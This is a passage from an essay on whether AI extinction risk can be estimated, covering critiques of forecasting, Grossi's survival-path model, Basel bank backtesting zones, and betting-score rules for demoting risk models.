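That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Their written reasons contained few quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction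 are more likely to take up forecasting it.

### How many questions would expose an overestimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good scores on past questions cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster knows and reports every probability, while another also knows them but never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need about a hundred million questions under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

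These figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the outcomes outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about a thousand questions on such events would be enough under either rule. Detecting a worse exaggeration takes fewer questions. If somebody gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. This is the 3/n rule applied to questions instead of years.

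Such an overestimate can therefore sometimes be detected, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it is "simply empirically undetectable." They are right in practice about extinction, because nobody can score forecasts on 300 independent questions about the end of humanity. Skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to extinction.

### Deciding without a number

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a measure costs C and would cut a risk by a fraction r, and the catastrophe would do damage L. The measure is worth its cost if the probability p of the catastrophe satisfies

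p × r × L > C

If a government values the damage from a catastrophe at $100 trillion but refuses to spend $100 billion to cut the risk by a tenth, it is acting as if the probability were below 1%, even if it has never estimated that probability. Pinker made a similar point about war in response to Taleb, arguing that resources are finite and people must judge which risks deserve them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify their probabilities, while people who leave things alone do not. They don't object to companies using forecasts privately. This is a respectable political principle about who has to give reasons, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. It also doesn't support their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which they promise to defend in a later essay. A reader objected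 that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since someone who cannot estimate the risk cannot easily know that a policy would raise it.

Uncertainty about a risk is also no reason to assume the risk is low. An official who considers 0.01%, 1% and 10% equally plausible has an average estimate of 3.7%, mostly because of the 10%. If the official discarded the 10% because nobody can justify it, consistency would require discarding the 0.01% too. But 3.7% is a poor basis for a budget, because including 50% as a fourth equally plausible figure would raise the average to about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to worry about this, especially when people consider extinction so bad that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else.

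### Unknown ways to survive

Marco Grossi thinks part of the problem lies in the structure of the models. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) examines a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, which lists four ways for humanity to survive. Technical barriers might prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing those, powerful AI might have goals that keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

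Grossi first questions the 50% estimate for oversight. People will probably need trustworthy AI to supervise powerful AI, so if alignment fails, some methods of oversight will fail too. If those methods account for half of oversight's chance of success, oversight's chance of failure rises to 75% and the total rises to 9.4%.

His deeper objection concerns possibilities missing from the list. A modeller can add a "catch-all" for other ways to survive and give it a 50% chance of failing, which halves the probability of doom to 3.1%. But if the catch-all contains four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability falls to 0.39%. Because nobody knows how many there are, Grossi concludes that we probably can't give a number or a range for the probability of doom, only a figure conditional on the catch-all.

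That conclusion is too strong for the range. In this model, extra ways to survive can only lower the probability of doom, so the chance that all four known ways fail is an upper bound. But the four inputs are too poorly supported to make the bound valuable, because the 50% figures express ignorance.

Grossi also points out that attempts to reduce the risk can change it. Suppose an alarming incident leads governments to attempt a ban, and AI research loses its funding. If somebody builds powerful AI anyway, the methods for controlling it may be out of date, making oversight less likely to work. A model that multiplies four fixed numbers leaves out this effect. Modellers could include it by making the chance that oversight works depend on whether a ban was tried, but they would need another number that nobody has measured.

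### What a negative finding is worth

When a team finds that it can't estimate a risk, that finding stops people from treating 0.38% or 3% as measurements, and it can still inform decisions. The table applies the cost formula to three invented measures against a catastrophe valued at $100 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Reduction in risk | Worth it if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of AI incidents | $1 billion | One tenth | 0.01% |
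| Outside testing of every advanced model | $100 billion | One tenth | 1% |
| A long halt to AI development | $10 trillion | One half | 20% |

The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave figures between 0.25% and 12%. Across that range, incident reporting is worth its cost and the long halt is not, so better estimates would change neither decision. The range is too wide to settle only the decision about outside testing, which depends on where in it the true figure lies.

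The table's thresholds are only as reliable as its other inputs. Someone who counts the lives of future generations would value the loss far above $100 trillion, which lowers every threshold. For those who trust no range, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who commented on their essay added that the policies should also help if the risk is high, a condition that cheap measures are less likely to meet.

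After a negative finding, researchers can also redirect their effort towards quantities they can bound. After Parkfield, seismologists put less work into predicting the dates of earthquakes and more into forecasting how strongly the ground would shake. In AI, a company could plant 300 violations of its safety rules and check whether its monitoring system detects them. If it catches all 300, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that real violations resemble the planted ones. This test measures a safeguard that the company can improve, though it does not give a probability of extinction.

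The finding can also show which data are missing. Braumoeller told 80,000 Hours that researchers had studied why wars start but had barely studied why some grow so large. Further research on escalation might reveal more about the largest wars than another decade of counting wars would.

A team needs an upper bound on a risk to call it low, so "not estimable with this evidence" does not mean "low". There is such a bound for natural extinction but not for extinction from AI.

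A risk that can't be estimated from the present record might still be estimated later from other evidence. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, yet astronomers found a way to estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that estimates for AI could improve in theory, though they don't expect this soon. To show that a risk can never be estimated, someone would have to rule out every kind of evidence that anyone might collect, which is much harder than showing that the present evidence is too weak.

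A team should therefore say which quantity it could not estimate, what data it used, how precise an answer the decision required, and what would reopen the question. Clauset came close to doing this when he calculated that it would take another 100 to 140 years of data on the sizes and dates of wars between states to reveal a change. Spagat and colleagues reopened the question much sooner by counting the wars his database had left out.

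## Bank risk models and a demotion rule written in advance

Clauset calculated how many more years of data his question needed, but nobody had agreed what to do once the data arrived. Banking regulators have decided this in advance for the models banks use to measure their own risk. Banks must compare each model's forecasts with the results of every trading day, and regulators have published how many misses require a bank to hold more capital or stop using the model.

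A team that forecasts extinction can't use this test, because it needs a year of daily results. The team can still set the penalties in advance, using a different kind of statistical test that works with a few dozen outcomes.

### Counting the bad days

A bank can lose money on its shares, bonds and currencies whenever prices move. Its value-at-risk is the daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If a bank reports a value-at-risk of £10 million, it expects two or three "exceptions", or days when it loses more than that, in a year of roughly 250 trading days.

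The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international standards, published a test of these forecasts in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The current version is in the Committee's *Internal models approach*. A bank counts its exceptions twice, once using its actual losses and once using the losses it would have made if it had kept the previous evening's positions all day. The test uses the higher count. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by losing records.

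| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier on the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber (formerly yellow) | 5 to 9 | 1.70, rising to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The multipliers are a mild form of demotion. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's losses exceed its value-at-risk on 2% of days, and that its figure is therefore too low. If daily results follow a bell curve, the right figure is about 13% higher, which matches the increase in the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70. The bank keeps its model, and the higher multiplier corrects for the model's apparent error. The Committee notes that extreme losses are more common in real markets than under a bell curve, which would call for a larger correction.

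This test catches only models that understate risk. A bank with no exceptions gets the same multiplier as a bank with four, even though a correct model would have a year without exceptions only 8% of the time. A bank has a reason not to overstate its risk, because it would then have to hold more capital than it needs. A team estimating the chance of extinction has no such reason, so a test of its model has to catch errors in both directions.

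### Why there are three zones

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each number of exceptions for correct and incorrect models, assuming that the 250 days are independent. The table groups those probabilities by zone.

| True exception rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
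| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model falls outside the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model with a 2% exception rate, twice what it should be, stays inside it about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If regulators rejected every model with three or more exceptions, they would miss the 2% model 12% of the time but reject 46% of correct models. If they rejected only models with seven or more, they would reject 1.4% of correct models but miss the 2% model 76% of the time.

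The Basel Committee decided against a single threshold for this reason. In the amber zone, supervisors raise the multiplier but should encourage the bank to explain the result, since it could come from a good or a bad model. In the red zone, the model is almost certainly faulty, and supervisors automatically raise the multiplier or withdraw the model.

The Committee started the amber zone at the smallest number of exceptions for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. That number is five. Because five exceptions already put a bank in the amber zone, the false-alarm rate is 10.8%, not the 5% that the definition seems to imply. A team that borrows a threshold should calculate the error rates itself.

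### Losing permission to use a model

Large banks divide their trading among desks, such as one for government bonds and another for currency options, and each desk must pass its own tests. A desk fails if, in the most recent 12 months, it has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% value-at-risk or more than 30 to its 97.5% value-at-risk. The bank must then calculate the desk's capital with the standardised approach, a set of formulas that regulators wrote.

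These thresholds are lenient, because a correct model would produce only about 2.5 and 6 exceptions on average, respectively. A correct model has about a two-in-a-million chance of exceeding the first threshold, but the Committee's probabilities imply that a desk with a true exception rate of 5%, five times too high, would stay within it 52% of the time. Leniency can be justified when a bank has many desks. With fifty desks, a test that failed one correct model in ten would remove five good models a year.

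Exceptions are rare, so a desk can go a year without any even if its model leaves out something important. The Basel Committee therefore adds a second test that can expose a faulty model without waiting for exceptions. It compares two versions of each day's profit, one from the risk model's valuation of the desk's positions and the other from the systems that produce the bank's reported results. The desk fails if the rank correlation between the two series is below 0.7, or if their distributions differ by more than 0.12 on a standard measure. While a team that forecasts catastrophes waits for outcomes, it can likewise check whether its model reproduces known facts about laboratories or warning systems.

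Banks must repeat both tests every quarter under a related chapter of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) standard. A desk that failed the profit comparison can return to its own model once it reaches the green zone of that test and has stayed within the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months.

Supervisors may, however, let desks keep their models if a financial crisis or similar upheaval causes exceptions at several banks at once, provided the banks update the models quickly. The Basel Committee reserves this escape clause for "the most extraordinary, systemic circumstances". The clause is sensible because one shock can make many good models fail together, but it also excuses models when they matter most. Having supervisors rather than banks decide when it applies is a partial safeguard.

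The desk rule took effect in the Committee's standard on 1 January 2023 and was still the current text in August 2026. But the Committee can't make law, so even a rule with exact thresholds depends on regulators being willing to enforce it, and some of the largest financial centres have not yet applied this one. Britain's regulator has postponed the part on banks' own models until 1 January 2028. According to the finance magazine IFR, it cited uncertainty about when other jurisdictions would act. In the European Union, *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026) describes a transitional multiplier that banks can use from the first quarter of 2027 if the new rules raise their capital requirements. The United States opened a consultation on a new version of its own rules in March 2026.

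### What banks have that existential-risk teams lack

A bank gets about 250 results a year for each desk. A team that resolves ten questions a year would need 25 years to collect as many, and its model would have changed many times by then.

When a desk fails its model tests, the bank can also fall back on the standardised approach, which gives a capital figure the same day. The supervisor therefore never has to choose between a bad number and no number. Existential-risk teams rarely prepare a replacement, which makes demotion seem more drastic than it needs to be. A written baseline can serve as a partial replacement.

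Bank regulators, like teams that model existential risk, test a proxy for the quantity they care about. The capital requirement depends on average losses in the worst cases over periods longer than a day, but the backtest checks a one-day loss. The Basel Committee explains that a bank's positions change too much over several days for a longer comparison to mean much. Still, a one-day loss is much closer to the losses that determine the capital requirement than the price of hydrogen is to human extinction.

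### A score for a handful of outcomes

With few outcomes, a team will want to look at the results as each one comes in, but repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of rejecting a correct model. If a team tests each of 20 independent batches of results at the 5% level, a correct model has a 64% chance of failing at least once. The team needs a test that stays valid however often it checks the results.

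One such test compares the model with a baseline, one forecast at a time. Once the outcome is known, the team calculates

ratio = baseline's probability for what happened / model's probability for what happened

Suppose the model gives an event 10% and the baseline gives it 40%. If the event happens, the ratio is 0.4/0.1, or 4. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. When the model's 10% is right, the average ratio is 0.1 × (0.4/0.1) + 0.9 × (0.6/0.9), which is 0.4 + 0.6, or 1. The average is 1 whatever the baseline forecasts, because the model's probabilities cancel and leave the baseline's, which add up to 1.

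The team multiplies the ratios together as outcomes arrive. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) treats this kind of product as a sceptic's winnings. The sceptic starts with one dollar and bets against the model at the odds implied by its probabilities, staking everything each time but never going into debt. If the model is right, the bets are fair and nobody can expect to profit. A sceptic who turns one dollar into twenty has either been lucky or found something wrong with the model.

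If the model is right, the sceptic has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. Suppose the sceptic stops on reaching $20. Expected wealth can't exceed the original $1, however long the betting lasts, but a chance above 5% of reaching $20 would be enough to raise it above $1. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives a version in which the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Because this bound covers the whole sequence of outcomes, the team can check the score after each one and stop whenever it chooses.

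The outcomes don't have to be independent, and the team doesn't need a theory of how they arise. The model only has to take earlier outcomes into account in each new forecast. Choe and Ramdas follow the statistician Philip Dawid's principle of judging forecasters on the forecasts they made and the outcomes that occurred, not on what they would have said if events had gone differently.

The natural logarithm of the score is the model's total log-score penalty minus the baseline's, so the score reaches 20 when the model has fallen 3.0 points behind. In the long run, this happens only if the baseline's probabilities are, on average, closer to the truth than the model's. A model with small errors will usually avoid demotion if the baseline is worse. But the 5% guarantee is exact only for a model that is right, and an imperfect model may have a higher chance of being demoted after an unlucky run.

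This also solves most of the problem with baselines that predict nothing will happen. Suppose a model gives ten independent events 5% each, a baseline gives them 0.1% each, and none happens. Each ratio is only 0.999/0.95, and the product of all ten is about 1.7. It would take 60 such non-events in a row to reach 20. But the baseline must never give any outcome a probability of zero. If that outcome occurred, the score would fall to zero and stay there, however badly the model did afterwards.

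How long the test takes depends on the size of the error. The table is for the case where the baseline is correct and events happen 40% of the time.

| Model's probability | Approximate number of outcomes needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 29 |
| 30% | 133 |

Counting exceptions reveals large model errors quickly enough to be useful, but not small ones. Even a bank would need about 765 trading days, or three years, to detect that the true exception rate was 2% when its model predicted 1%.

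Choe and Ramdas also developed a test for a looser question, which of two forecasters is better on average, without assuming that either is right. They used it to compare the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds were better, but it took about 10,000 games, or four seasons, to establish this with 95% confidence. Telling two competent forecasters apart can take this many outcomes, and no existential-risk team will have them.

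### Trying the score on the tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how easily someone could misuse the score. Take the superforecasters as the model and the experts as the baseline. On the four surprising AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted, the running product is:

| Result | Experts' probability / superforecasters' | Running product |
|---|---|---|
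| MATH | 21.4 / 9.3 = 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25 / 7.2 = 3.5 | 8.0 |
| QuALITY | 43.5 / 20.1 = 2.2 | 17.3 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6 / 2.3 = 3.7 | 65 |

A score of 65 isn't a valid rejection of the superforecasters' probabilities, partly because the institute picked out these four questions after 38 had resolved. Shafer insists that a sceptic declare each bet before the outcome. Otherwise, the sceptic can make almost any forecaster look bad. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 38 independent events a one-in-three chance, while a baseline gives each two in three. The ratio is 2 for every event that happens and 0.5 for every event that doesn't. About 13 events will happen, and anyone who picks five of them afterwards gets a score of 2⁵, or 32, against a perfect model. The score for all 38 would be about 2¹³ × 0.5²⁵, or 1 in 4,096.

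*A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) points out that this rule is harder to forget when people think in terms of bets, because a bet has to be placed before the outcome is known. Otherwise, people can notice an improbable event afterwards and claim that it refutes a theory.

The pace of AI progress also linked the four results. Suppose three events always happen together or not at all, with a true probability of 10%. The model gives each event 10%, and the baseline gives each 40%. If all three happen, the score rises to 4³, or 64, and the model fails. The chance of this is 10%, twice the promised maximum, even though each of the model's forecasts is right.

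Links like this would do no harm if the forecasters could update their probabilities as events happened. Once the first of the three events has happened, a forecaster who understands the link will give the other two 100%, and the sceptic can win nothing more. But the tournament's participants gave their probabilities in 2022, and the institute didn't ask them again as the results came in. Superforecasters who had seen the benchmark scores would probably have given more than 2.3% to a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in 2025. Choe and Ramdas have to extend their method to cover forecasts made several steps before the outcome.

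A valid way to combine linked forecasts made at the same time is to average their ratios instead of multiplying them. If the model is right, each ratio has an expected value of 1, so their average does too, however closely the events are linked. Averaging is equivalent to the sceptic splitting one dollar among the bets. Shafer describes a scientist who tries 20 possible causes and finds one that is significant at the 5% level. If she bet a dollar on each, she lost 19 of the bets and collected $20 on the other, which only returned the $20 she had staked.

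The four AI ratios average 2.9, which is far below 20 but still too high because of how the institute chose the questions.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

Checking whether a model is calibrated is no substitute for comparing it with the baseline. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can achieve almost perfect calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

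The forecaster's method is to keep correcting his record. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when he said 40%, and on less than 50% of the days when he said 50%. Saying 40% now improves his record if the day is dry, and saying 50% improves it if it rains. By choosing between the two at random, he can keep any sequence of weather from hurting his record for long.

More elaborate tests have the same problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) shows that if a test always passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities, someone with no knowledge can also produce forecasts that pass it, whatever the outcomes. The proof shows that a suitable way of randomising the forecasts exists, but finding it may be impractical. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) constructs a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass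 only by solving very hard computational problems.

Existential-risk teams are unlikely to randomise their forecasts to fool anyone, but the results matter because they show that even a long record of good calibration doesn't prove knowledge. One protection they suggest is to make the forecaster hand over a complete theory at the start, which fixes the forecast for every possible series of outcomes. Economists have found tests that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate if the forecaster has to do this. Depositing a model's code before the first outcome comes close to meeting this requirement.

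The other protection is to compare the forecaster with a rival. An ignorant forecaster may be able to pass a test alone, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on their records can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses rivals differently, checking whether each forecaster is calibrated when the others disagree with it. When one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and another gives 30%, it should rain on about 70% of those days if the first is right. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass the test whatever the others predict.

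A model of existential risk and its rival may both be uninformative. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test is guaranteed to give a correct answer only when one expert is informed. Losing to a poor baseline is therefore still a good reason to demote a model, even though beating one is only a weak reason to promote it.

### A rule for an invented team

Suppose a team models accidents at laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. The model estimates the yearly probability that an accident will start an outbreak, and a funder uses it to set its laboratory safety budget. The team also extends the model to estimate the chance of human extinction. The rule below is a proposal based on the Basel Committee's tests and the work on betting scores, not an established standard. The team and the funder would sign it before the first forecast.

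| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Scope | The rule sets the role of the outbreak probability. The extinction probability stays exploratory whatever the score, because no question tests it. |
| Frozen model | The funder keeps a dated copy of the code. Each quarter the model may take in new data, but only in the way the code specifies. |
| Baseline | If an event happened in k of the last 20 quarters, its probability for the next quarter is (k + 1)/22. This is never 0 or 1. |
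| Question list | The funder chooses three yes-or-no questions for each of the next 12 quarters before anyone runs the model on them. |
| Resolver | Two outsiders settle each question without seeing the forecasts, before the team issues the next quarter's. If they disagree, the team calculates the score under both answers. |
| Score | The team averages the quarter's three ratios and multiplies the running score, which starts at 1, by that average. A missing forecast counts as a ratio of 2. |
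| Revision log | For every change, the team records the date, the reason and at least one new prediction that could fail. The running score continues across revisions. |
| Demotion | The thresholds in the next table apply automatically. For disputed questions, the score must pass the threshold under the answer kinder to the model. |
| Reinstatement | After a demotion, the team starts a second score with the ratios turned upside down. If it reaches 20 on new questions, the model moves up one step and both scores return to 1. |
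| Exceptions | Only the funder may suspend the rule, for a reason listed in advance, such as a change in the law on reporting accidents. |

The thresholds follow Shafer's suggestion that a score of 5 might deserve attention, while 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

| Score | Chance of ever reaching it if the model is right | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | At most 20% | The team publishes an explanation, and the model keeps its role |
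| 20 | At most 5% | From basis for decisions to one input among several |
| 100 | At most 1% | From one input to exploratory tool |
| 1,000 | At most 0.1% | From exploratory tool to archive |

Here is how the first quarter might go.

| Event | Past quarters with the event | Baseline | Model | Happened? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A listed laboratory reports an infection | 10 of 20 | 50% | 25% | Yes | 2.00 |
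| A regulator closes a listed laboratory | 5 of 20 | 27% | 20% | No | 0.91 |
| A listed laboratory reports a missing sample | 4 of 20 | 23% | 10% | Yes | 2.27 |

The average ratio is 1.73, which becomes the running score. If the averages for the next five quarters are 1.6, 0.9, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.2, the score goes to 2.8, 2.5, 5.2, 9.9 and 21.8. The team has to explain itself after a year, and six months later the model is no longer used as a basis for decisions. If the score then falls to 15, the model stays demoted, because it can be reinstated only through the second score.

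That makes reinstatement harder than it is for a bank. A trading desk can return after a year within the limits because the year contains 250 results. This team would have 12, and a bad model could easily answer 12 questions without an obvious failure. If the model correctly assigns 10% to independent events to which the baseline assigns 40%, reinstatement would take about ten quarters.

Keeping the score across revisions stops a team from escaping a bad record by releasing a new version. This is still fair to a team that has improved its model, because better forecasts will bring the score down. Readers can use the log to see whether the changes led to new predictions or only explained old misses.

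The rule is slow to detect moderate errors, partly because averaging the ratios discards some of the evidence when the questions are independent. If the events are independent and happen 40% of the time, as the baseline predicts, a model that gives them 10% would typically reach 20 in five or six quarters. A model that gives them 20% would take about four years, and one that gives them 30% would take almost 20. The rule can detect errors faster if the model simulates many possible futures and gives a probability for each combination of answers, because the team can then use a single ratio for the whole combination instead of averaging.

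The team should run this calculation before it signs, to find out how large an error in the outbreak probability would have to be to change the funder's budget, and whether the 36 questions could reveal an error of that size within three years. If they couldn't, a low score would mean very little, and the model should start as one input instead of a basis for decisions.

A team could also keep the score near 1 by forecasting whatever the baseline forecasts. The rule would never demote such a model, but the funder could replace it with the baseline without losing accuracy. It also matters that the funder chooses the questions, because a team could favour ones on which it expected the model and the baseline to agree. The score would then stay near 1 even if the model did much worse than the baseline on other questions.

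Finally, to be able to act on a demotion immediately, the funder should calculate two safety budgets before the first quarter begins, one using the model and one using the baseline and a panel's median. The second is a fallback, like the capital figure that a bank's standardised approach supplies when a trading desk fails. The difference between the budgets is the amount of money that depends on a model the funder has not yet tested. If the difference is small, a demotion will change spending little.
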